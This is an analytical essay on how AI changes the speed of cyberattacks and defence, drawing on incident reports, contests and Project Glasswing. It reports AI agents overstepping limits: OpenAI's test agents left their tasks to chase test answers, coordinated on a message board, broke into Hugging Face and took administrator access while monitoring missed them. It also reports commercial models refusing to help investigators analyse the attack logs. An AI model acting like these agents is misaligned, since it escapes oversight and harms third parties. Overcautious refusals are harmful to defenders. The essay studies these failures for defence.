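| Average breakout time | 98 minutes (2021) | 29 minutes |
| Median hand-off between groups | over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds |
| Median dwell time | 11 days (2024) | 14 days |

CrowdStrike's fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds.

CrowdStrike sees the attacks on its own customers, and Mandiant sees the ones that organisations hire it to investigate, so neither has a random sample of intrusions. Both also sell security services, so they benefit financially when organisations worry about attackers.

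Better defence can lower the average breakout time even if no attacker speeds up, because the average leaves out intruders who are stopped on the first machine. Suppose five intruders would take 10, 20, 60, 120 and 280 minutes to reach a second machine, an average of 98. If defenders learn to stop anyone who takes longer than an hour, only the first three break out, and their average is 30 minutes. Attackers probably have become faster, but the published averages don't show how much of the fall comes from faster attackers and how much from better defence.

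Even so, an old rule for defenders is now too slow. CrowdStrike's guideline was to detect an intruder in 1 minute, investigate in 10 and remove them in 60, which takes 71 minutes if the steps follow one another. The average breakout took 118 minutes in 2018, according to the Russian technology site iXBT, so a company that kept to the guideline would usually have removed an intruder while they were still on one machine. In 2025, the average intruder would have moved to other machines before the 71 minutes were up.

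Defenders can still stop an intruder after breakout, since an intruder on a second machine may still have to find something worth taking. In the fastest cases reported by the security company Palo Alto Networks, intruders went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes. In one of CrowdStrike's cases, the theft began within four minutes.

Hand-off times have fallen much more, by a factor of about 1,300. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others, who carry out the extortion. The first group used to advertise its access and wait for a buyer. Now it often installs the second group's tools during the original infection, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). The time saved comes from making the decision beforehand, as the company with a preset rule for disconnecting its network does, rather than from faster thinking.

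Kutscher also writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches. Most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

Median dwell time, the time intruders spend in a network before being detected, instead rose from 11 days to 14, although it had been 146 days in 2015. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who took remote IT jobs under false identities. These intruders gain more by staying hidden than by moving quickly. Ransomware attackers reveal themselves when they demand payment, so a change in the mix of crimes can change the median even if companies are no better or worse at detecting intruders.

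Extra speed is worth little against a company that takes two weeks to notice an intruder, but it becomes more valuable as detection improves.

### Intrusions run by AI agents

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, sometimes making several requests per second, while people approved the main steps. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude's results also included passwords that didn't work, so people had to check the results.

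If the remaining 10 to 20 per cent of the work originally took 10 to 20 per cent of the time, and people did it no faster than before, the whole campaign could have run at most five to ten times faster. An attacker can remove this limit by no longer requiring human approval, but then nobody catches the false claims.

In *Zero-Day Zero*, an article for the security company Qualys, Abbasi (2025) concludes from the campaign that defenders no longer have days or weeks before attackers exploit a newly published flaw. That may be right for organisations with known, unpatched flaws, but most of the organisations in this campaign apparently kept the attackers out. Anthropic also closed the attackers' accounts over about ten days as it worked out the extent of the campaign. It could not have done so if the attackers had been running a model on their own computers.

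Later intrusions better show how long an attack takes when AI does much of the work. Sysdig, a cloud security company, described an attack in November 2025 in which the intruder gained administrator privileges in less than ten minutes. Vectra AI, another security company, thinks a person probably directed that attack and used language models to speed up parts of it. In a case from May 2026 that Sysdig investigated, attackers went from first access to stealing a database in under an hour, according to Security Magazine.

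Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' investigation team, reported in September 2026 on a ransomware attack in which AI agents worked through a company's network in under ten hours. The team estimates that human operators would have needed about two weeks, which makes the agents about 34 times faster in elapsed time. If the people worked eight-hour days, the agents were only about eight times faster in working hours. The attacker told the investigators during ransom negotiations which kinds of AI had carried out the attack.

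Saving two weeks could have decided the outcome in this case. In half of the intrusions in Mandiant's sample, the victim or an outsider detected the intruder within 14 days. People who needed two weeks would therefore have run a serious risk of being discovered before they finished, much higher than the risk for agents that finished in ten hours. The comparison is rough because detection times vary widely and agents may produce more detectable activity than people.

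According to iXBT, CrowdStrike's late-2026 report estimates that an AI agent can issue about 1,500 commands per hour, or one every 2.4 seconds, while a person issues a few dozen per hour. However, a person may achieve more with each command, and Microsoft noticed duplicated effort in one of the attacks it studied.

The same report describes a campaign against healthcare organisations in Argentina. An agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a defence blocked it and obtained protected login data 17 minutes later. The attackers got into at least 15 organisations and stole medical records from at least one. CrowdStrike recorded three times as many intrusions involving agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first.

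Microsoft published two faster cases. In November, it described an agent that went from searching for exposed passwords to extracting a company's stored secrets in five minutes, as Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* reports. In December, it described an attack on an internet provider in which the intruders were searching customer records seven minutes after their first detected activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes* (2026) adds that Microsoft could not establish that the AI had acted without human direction. The intruders may also have been inside for longer, because the seven minutes are counted from the first activity Microsoft detected.

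David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, said on television in November that AI agents had stolen a client's data and encrypted its files in 14 minutes, and that the client noticed nothing for about four and a half hours. As IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* points out, nobody has independently verified this. If it is true, human attackers who took four hours would also have finished before the client noticed.

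These cases probably make agents look faster and more successful than they usually are, because companies publish their most striking investigations. But they may also leave out more careful groups, since CrowdStrike found some of the attackers because they had left their files where anyone could read them. Outsiders have examined very few of these intrusions in detail. The main exception is the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face.

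### Nineteen minutes and twenty-eight hours

On 21 September 2026, intruders using an AI agent broke into the systems of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a largely volunteer organisation that warns people about flaws in their software. They used two flaws in its helpdesk software for which no patch existed. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026), the agent then gained full control of the helpdesk server within seconds and went on to copy data from other services.

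iXBT gives the times for the institute's response.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Detect the intrusion | 19 minutes |
| Prepare a first response | 19 hours |
| Contain the attack | 9 hours |
| Total | 28 hours 19 minutes |

DIVD CSIRT, the institute's incident team, dates its case from 22 September, the day after the attack, which fits a delay of this length.

Detection took about 1 per cent of the total, so even instant detection would hardly have shortened it. A rule requiring staff to disconnect the server on any serious alarm could have cut the 28 hours to perhaps half an hour. The agent would still have taken control of the helpdesk server, but would have had far less time to copy data.

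The agent achieved only part of what it could have. DIVD credits its response team and the barriers between sections of its network with keeping the attackers from getting deeper. Such barriers don't depend on how quickly anyone responds, because they are in place before an attack begins.

DIVD called the attack "loud and very very messy". The agent interfered with its own work by running one kind of attack on top of another, and it left so many explanatory comments in its code that investigators could more easily reconstruct the attack. A quieter human intruder might have avoided detection for much longer than 19 minutes. More than a day passed before containment, which would have given a competent person plenty of time to steal the same data, so it's hard to attribute the loss to the agent's speed.

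### Hutchins's objection

Hutchins argues that "machine speed" is a marketing phrase for something attackers have had for decades. In 1988, the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet in less than a day. By 2021, the Emotet malware had infected 1.6 million systems, partly by replying to e-mails in its victims' inboxes. Hutchins describes language models as one of the slowest forms of automation, and reckons that the WannaCry worm could have infected hundreds of machines in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting.

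The figures support him on raw speed. In the 29 seconds that CrowdStrike's agent needed to change tactics, Slammer could have multiplied about tenfold. An agent that researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere tested in a simulated company network took over nearly 70 per cent of the machines in about a week, according to Business Standard. That is roughly a thousand times as long as Slammer took to spread across the internet.

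Unlike Slammer, the Toronto agent had to find weaknesses in its targets and make its own plans. A worm fails on every machine that lacks the flaw it was built to exploit, however fast it retries, whereas an agent can look for another way in. Microsoft's investigators saw the attackers of the internet provider get around a blocked connection within minutes. The investigators took this as strong evidence that AI was helping to run the attack, because nobody could have scripted a response to that particular obstacle in advance.

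So although an agent is slower than a worm, it matters more that it is faster than the people who would otherwise do the adapting. It can also write ordinary programs for the parts of an attack that need to run quickly, much as GPT-6 Astra did in the video games.

In his article of 3 September 2026, Hutchins also claimed that most criminals had not adopted generative AI, "at least not yet", because they could buy better services that didn't use it. By 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, so this claim may already be out of date.

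His practical advice has held up better. He argues that defenders should concentrate on preventing attacks, which works against both fast and slow intruders, and that buying AI to react to AI is a mistake. Eurasia Review reaches a similar conclusion from Microsoft's five-minute case. A security team that answers every alarm within five minutes could still be too late, but a system that refuses unauthorised requests doesn't depend on the team responding in time. Amazon also reported that some long AI-run attacks on East Asian universities failed.

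Defenders can't rely on prevention alone. No patch existed for the two flaws in DIVD's helpdesk software. Version 7 would have blocked this way in, because the first flaw can't be exploited there, but the software's makers learned of the flaw only after the attack. Kutscher reports that attackers now exploit flaws an average of seven days before a patch appears. Defenders can still limit the damage with internal barriers and backups that an intruder can't reach, but they need to detect and remove anyone who gets past the first barriers.

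Reacting automatically is also riskier for defenders than for attackers. Suchit Karnik of the Indian technology company RAH Infotech told Business Standard that attackers can experiment without worrying about false alarms, while a defender's software might shut down a business by mistake. He expects most companies to let AI handle routine alerts and to keep people in charge of critical decisions, though the people at DIVD needed 28 hours.

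Adaptive agents also make partial prevention less useful. An organisation that fixed nine out of ten flaws would have been safe from most worms, since each worm relied on one or two. An agent that can try all ten could still get in through the remaining flaw. According to the National Cyber Security Centre, many of the weaknesses exploited in recent AI-assisted attacks were familiar, in systems where security work had been neglected for years.

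## The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Over a weekend in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's internal systems, though nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and believed it had cut them off from the internet.

Both companies published detailed accounts, so we can time both the attackers and the defenders. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) also conducted an outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They read transcripts from about 1,300 agents in only six days, relying heavily on AI. They did not examine how OpenAI responded,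 so that part relies on OpenAI's own account.

### An exam with impossible questions

Each of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Some can't be solved. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken in the way the task requires.

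From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on the evening of 8 July one of them left a message where others could find it. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board over the next five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an experimental model OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, with some of its safeguards switched off for the test.

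Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted clues about how OpenAI's software scored the answers. Many agents had already worked out the answer they needed, but believed the software would reject it because they had not found it in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the software did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Hundreds of agents worked for days on this false assumption, which none of them could test without ending its own run.

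### One action every 22 seconds

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The first came at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, according to the summary that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. That averages about 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds. The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

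| Day in July | Actions recovered | Actions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 176 |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | 47 |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | 320 |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | 162 |
| Monday 13 (until 14:14) | 1,130 | 79 |

Nine people working without a break could have kept up with the agents, even on Saturday, if each had run 36 commands an hour, in line with CrowdStrike's estimate for human intruders. One agent running the 1,500 commands an hour that CrowdStrike estimated for AI would have been nearly five times as fast as all nine together.

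The count is incomplete because Hugging Face reconstructed it mainly from the logs of one outside server that the agents used as a base. If all 700 attackers shared the recovered actions equally, each took only about 25 in four and a half days. They spent much of their effort communicating with one another. Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by the end of 13 July, or about one every six seconds.

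The main steps took the following times. Most are reconstructions by Wijk and colleagues, so they are approximate.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 08:00 | An agent asks the others for a way to log in to Hugging Face |
| 10 July, 09:40 | Another agent finds working login credentials |
| 11 July, 04:40 | Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's live systems |
| 11 July, 16:00 | Agents first run their own commands there |
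| 12 July, 01:30 | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop running |
| 12 July, early morning | Agents have administrator-level access to several groups of servers |

For part of the attack, the agents had to wait for people. On Friday, the quietest day, some agents asked the owners of private datasets for permission to see them. The first request went unanswered for almost 26 hours. A few owners agreed, but others never replied.

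### Speed, numbers and persistence

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running their first command on a Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours. This fast part of the attack followed more than two days of searching.

Most of what the agents tried in that search failed. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's engineers as saying that a capable human could have found and used the same weaknesses, which included overly broad access and long-lived credentials. The engineers thought the agents differed from a human attacker in how many routes they tried and how often they went back to old leads. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* agrees that the moves were familiar but considers the attacker's speed and autonomy new.

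Having many agents helped in a way that speed alone could not have. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own test results, so that the others could learn from them. One volunteer's run ended permanently when it tried to trigger a reset, and the others warned against repeating the attempt. A single agent, however fast, could not have continued after an experiment like that. This is at least one exception to the suggestion in *Superintelligence 5* that one fast mind can do more or less anything a comparable group can. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached, even in a very long run.

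Discoveries also spread quickly because there were so many agents. Agents found the first way to extract data before dawn on Saturday, and by about noon hundreds of others had left their own tasks to join in. Human hackers share discoveries too, but few groups have hundreds of members who can all switch tasks in a morning.

Speed still mattered, because Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday, but a modest advantage was enough, as at Sedan in 1940. The last recorded action came about 57 hours after the agents first extracted data, and they had needed about 24 of those hours to gain control of several groups of servers. An attacker half as fast would probably have managed this too, but one a third as fast would have been too late, assuming that Hugging Face had responded at the same time. A human team that needed two weeks, as Unit 42 estimated for the ransomware attack it studied,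 would have been far too late.

### Hugging Face's weekend

Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out serious security alerts. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with revealing the intrusion by connecting several signals. Hugging Face's staff then removed the intruders, fixed the faults that had let them in, rebuilt the affected servers and began replacing credentials.

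noze's summary of the later technical report is less flattering. Several security tools raised alerts during the attack, but Hugging Face did not give them a high enough priority or put them together into one picture while it was under way. Both accounts can be true if the AI made the connection late. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes, "any day of the week". That wording suggests the weekend had cost it time, and the agents did nearly half of their recorded work on the Saturday.

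The thousands of failed attempts also made the successful ones harder to spot. Each one looked minor, and the staff had to compare events across several systems while the agents kept trying new routes.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to use commercial AI models to work out what the intruders had done. The models refused because the logs were full of attack commands and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. According to noze, these models were Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days.

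This analysis covered the complete log, so it must have saved most of that time after the agents had lost access. It was still useful, because a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the passwords and keys that the agents had collected, and replacing only those could have left the agents with a way back in. If a model's refusal delays an investigator by hours during a live attack, the harm may be much greater. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

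The lasting damage was small. The agents copied some of Hugging Face's private code and reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the hacking tests. The company found no changes to its public models and datasets.

### Ten weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had far more time than Hugging Face, and far more control because the agents were running on its own computers. Ten weeks passed between the first message from one agent to others and the day OpenAI linked the attack to its agents.

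| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file | None |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | Those who later handled the July incident do not learn how much this matters |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
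| 5 July | An alert follows the crash of an internal service that agents had overloaded | Staff take the service offline that day; testing resumes on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by unknown AI agents | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual use of credentials | Staff investigate and start stopping the tests |
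| 20 July | Credentials from both investigations match | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |

OpenAI failed to detect the agents' activity during the first two weeks of the messages in May and during the days of the attack. The company already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with what it learned from the incident.

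OpenAI's staff detected the activity but did not grasp its significance. On 27 June, they correctly traced the alert to the ExploitGym agents and found that they were exchanging messages. Eight days later, the people leading the response to the crash did not realise the message board existed or why it mattered. They fixed the immediate fault and rebuilt the service, which happened to delete the messages. The agents started a new board within about a day of the tests resuming.

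OpenAI had the most important facts two weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but the people who had them did not see the danger, and the people who could have stopped the tests did not have all of them. Better alarms would not have solved this problem, because in Boyd's terms OpenAI observed well enough in June but failed to orient. French officers in 1940 had similar trouble with pilots' reports of German columns in the Ardennes.

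In mid-July, OpenAI again failed to recognise an attack by its own agents. It knew that it was running thousands of hacking agents and that some had recently taken over one of its own services. But when Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it, OpenAI contacted the company thinking that it might be a victim too. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had collected, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attackers had used them.

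OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what was happening. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and closed 311 places where the agents had left messages. But agents had already gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July, the day of the alert. Shutting down every version of the experimental model took longer. OpenAI reported the job done by 23 July, then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

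OpenAI has since adopted a rule requiring staff to pause activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had rated it severe enough. Like the rule for disconnecting a company's network, it shortens the time to decide. Staff also don't have to understand an alarm fully before they stop the agents, which they failed to do in June.

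A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about the same moment early on Sunday, possibly by accident. Wijk and colleagues suspect that a process outside the agents' control killed them, since they had not been discussing an approaching limit on their runs. The rate of recorded actions on Sunday was half of Saturday's, and the attack had weakened considerably before Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents. If the coordinators had kept running, they might have got further before Monday.

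### Attackers who were not expecting a fight

On 13 July, some agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked. One assumed a service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another told the others that the login was dead. Although they had found ways around many earlier obstacles, these agents did not seem to realise that an opponent was now acting against them.

For most of the attack, nobody at Hugging Face or OpenAI was responding to the agents' moves, so the case shows how long the defenders took to notice and react, but very little about how the agents would cope with an opponent who fought back. The agents weren't trying to do harm or gain lasting power. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical timeline, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Attackers who wanted to cause damage could have used the same access to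 delete or alter data.

The agents also got in one another's way. One complained that another agent's programs kept blocking its work and that the other agent had ignored requests to pause. Another announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. The agents' heavy traffic crashed OpenAI's service on 4 July, which led to the alert the next day. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data, but more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board during the main attack joined in.

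Agents trusted messages on the board too easily. One stopped because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, but carried on when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. At first, any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, after one agent impersonated another by mistake, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one agent accepted a signature without checking it. Many agents also obeyed messages telling them to hold. If OpenAI's staff had been watching the board that weekend, they could probably have slowed the attack by posting a few of these messages themselves.

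## AI used for defence in DARPA's contest and Project Glasswing

AI can speed up defenders as well as attackers. A company can use it to repair flaws in its software before anyone attacks, or to detect and block an intruder who is already inside, as Hugging Face tried to do in July. If both sides gain equally, attackers lose the lead on which the argument from speed depends. The most detailed evidence is about repairs, and comes from a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and from Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

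### A contest with 63 planted flaws

DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025 to test whether AI systems could find and repair flaws without human help. Seven of 42 teams had qualified. Each team's system ran for about 143 hours, with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026).

The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. A system earned one or two points for an input that triggered a flaw, for example by crashing the program, and three to six for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking anything else. Late answers earned as little as half the points of immediate ones.

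DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the teams' combined results.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and patched 11 of them.

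DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task, but a task in its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* could be a proof that a flaw existed, a patch, or a correct judgement of a bug report. The seven teams together spent $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched, though much of that money paid for several teams to solve the same problem.

The systems were less reliable than these totals suggest. The second- and third-placed teams' systems stopped working partway through, and another team lost points for patches because of a bug in its submission software. Team Atlanta won with nearly 80 per cent more points than the runner-up, mainly because its system kept running. Reliability matters even more in a real attack, since an intruder can keep trying until the defence fails.

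People took much longer to check patches than the software took to write them. Zhang and colleagues later gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI agents, for a total of $341 in language-model fees. Some of the resulting patches passed every automatic test but were still wrong, so reviewers spent two person-weeks reading them. The agents used a model from early 2025. Newer models presumably write fewer bad patches, but someone still has to check for them.

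### Project Glasswing's growing queue

In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public that was unusually good at finding software flaws. The project aimed to repair important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws.

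Someone has to confirm that a suspected flaw in a program is real and report it privately to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers then write a patch, test whether it breaks anything, and release it. The flaw remains a danger until every organisation that uses the program has installed the new version, often after testing it on its own systems.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a count of the open-source flaws that have reached each step before installation. The first column shows the counts it reported in May.

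| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three flaws a day. The number of reports without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,500. At three a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear them, even if Anthropic sent no more. The real figure may be lower, because some reports are mistaken and many are recent. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have equally capable models much sooner, within 6 to 12 months.

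The bottleneck is now patching flaws rather than finding them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. That average presumably covers only flaws they had already patched, so it leaves out the slowest repairs. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck thinks Anthropic's figures are too favourable. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, about a third of the 629 in Anthropic's headline count. Anthropic had also marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's free scanning service. *The Anthropic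 Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) adds that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent of the same flaws.

VulnCheck sells information about which flaws matter, so it is not neutral. But if Garrity is right, the queue is less dangerous than it looks and wastes more of the maintainers' time.

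Companies fix their own code faster because they don't have to wait for volunteers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Customers of another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

Large companies also have long queues of flaws to fix. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that just over 9,300 patches, including those for open-source software, had been released by early October. One patch may repair several flaws, and a company that fixes its own website has no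 patch to release, so fewer flaws probably remain unfixed than these figures suggest.

### Forty-three days to install a patch

CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports figures from an annual study of security breaches by Verizon, an American telecoms company. The figures cover more than 13,000 organisations in 2025, and only flaws on a US government list of those that attackers were already using. The organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. They fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws, down from 38.

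*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) attributes the decline to growth in the number of cases, each a listed flaw on a particular system. Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied some of the data. The number of cases grew nearly eightfold in four years, while the median time from detecting a case to closing it stayed at nine days. The two medians measure different things, since an organisation can repair most of its computers within days and still take weeks to reach the last few.

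Writing patches faster helps only a little if users still take weeks to install them. As a rough example, if maintainers take two weeks to write a patch and users take 43 days to install it, the process takes 57 days. An AI that wrote the patch in 45 minutes would shorten this by about a quarter, to about 43 days. AI could also test new versions and install them automatically, but a hospital can't restart a scanner while a patient is in it, and old equipment may not work with the new software. A US health official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* said that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors.

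AI has also cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). A new patch can help them, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Releasing a patch sooner therefore protects the organisations that install it quickly but may expose the others sooner.

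Anthropic's new disclosure policy makes this trade-off harder to avoid. From January 2027, it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) explains that Anthropic no longer expects a flaw to stay secret for months, since another model may find it. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing the full technical details, instead of 45. The old wait was just long enough for the median organisation in Verizon's study to finish patching, and the new one is not. (The comparison is loose, because Verizon counts from the day an organisation detects the flaw.)

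### AI attackers against AI defenders

Neither project included a live attacker, but an earlier DARPA contest did. In 2016, seven programs attacked one another's software and patched their own without human help. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against human teams and came last. Mayhem didn't use a language model, so its defeat is weak evidence about current agents.

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches between two teams of language-model agents. Each team had a vulnerable machine, which one agent defended while another tried to break into the opponent's.

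| Result | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Attacker gains first access | 28.3% |
| Defender patches a flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patches a flaw and keeps the machine's services running | 23.9% |
| Defender also keeps every intruder out | 15.2% |

The defenders seemed to succeed almost twice as often as the attackers when they didn't have to keep the machine working. Once the researchers required that, the two sides' results did not differ significantly. Each side had only 46 attempts, so the experiment can't settle whether AI favours attack or defence. The answer also depends heavily on what counts as a successful defence, since a defender can easily secure a computer by stopping it from working.

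### Isolating a computer without asking

People who expect defenders to win point out that defenders own the network, so they can divide it with internal barriers, keep backups offline, and decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. The usual reply is that defenders have to stop every attempt, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

The reply is right about getting in, but an intruder must then avoid detection repeatedly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intruder has to take eight steps to reach a company's most valuable data and has an 80 per cent chance of going unnoticed at each. The chance of finishing unnoticed is 17 per cent. AI weakens this protection by making it easier to try many times. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84 per cent. In practice, the attempts would not be independent, because a defender who catches the first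 intruder can close the route the others need.

Catching an intruder helps only if someone acts in time, and the Dutch institute DIVD took more than a day. Software that isolates a suspicious computer without asking anyone avoids most of that delay, but it will sometimes isolate a healthy one. An automatic response is worthwhile when

share of alarms that are genuine > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + loss prevented by a genuine one)

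If isolating a healthy laptop wastes £200 of work, and isolating an infected one prevents a loss of £200,000, automatic isolation pays for itself even if only one alarm in 1,000 is genuine. Disconnecting the whole company might cost £500,000 when the alarm is false and prevent a loss of £2 million when it is genuine, so at least one alarm in five would have to be genuine. Companies can therefore let software isolate single machines long before it is reliable enough to disconnect the whole company.

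The calculation assumes that false alarms happen one at a time, but a single faulty update can cause thousands at once. In April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update that made its software identify an essential Windows XP file as a virus. The software removed or blocked the file on thousands of computers, which then kept restarting. About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed non-urgent operations and stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but many computers could no longer connect to a network, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

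A person who had to approve each removal would have noticed the mistake after a few computers. An attacker could also send false signals to make a company disconnect its own machines. White has a similar fear about automatic weapons.

These risks strengthen the case for preventing attacks, as Hutchins advises, but automatic responses can still be useful. An organisation can limit how many machines its software may isolate in an hour, much as an exchange limits how far a price may move. However, an attacker may then infect machines faster than the software is allowed to isolate them.

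### Defenders of the same kind as the attackers

Defending AI cancels an attacker's speed advantage only if it works for the defender. When criminals direct the attacking agents, a company has little reason to think that its own AI will help them. The risk is greater if the attacking agents are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers never intended. The company might then be relying on copies of the same model, or on a model that another company trained in a similar way, and these could be misaligned too.

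One danger is that the two share blind spots. If two detectors each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1 per cent. If the second is a copy of the first, they may still miss 10 per cent. Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set of tests. The more accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

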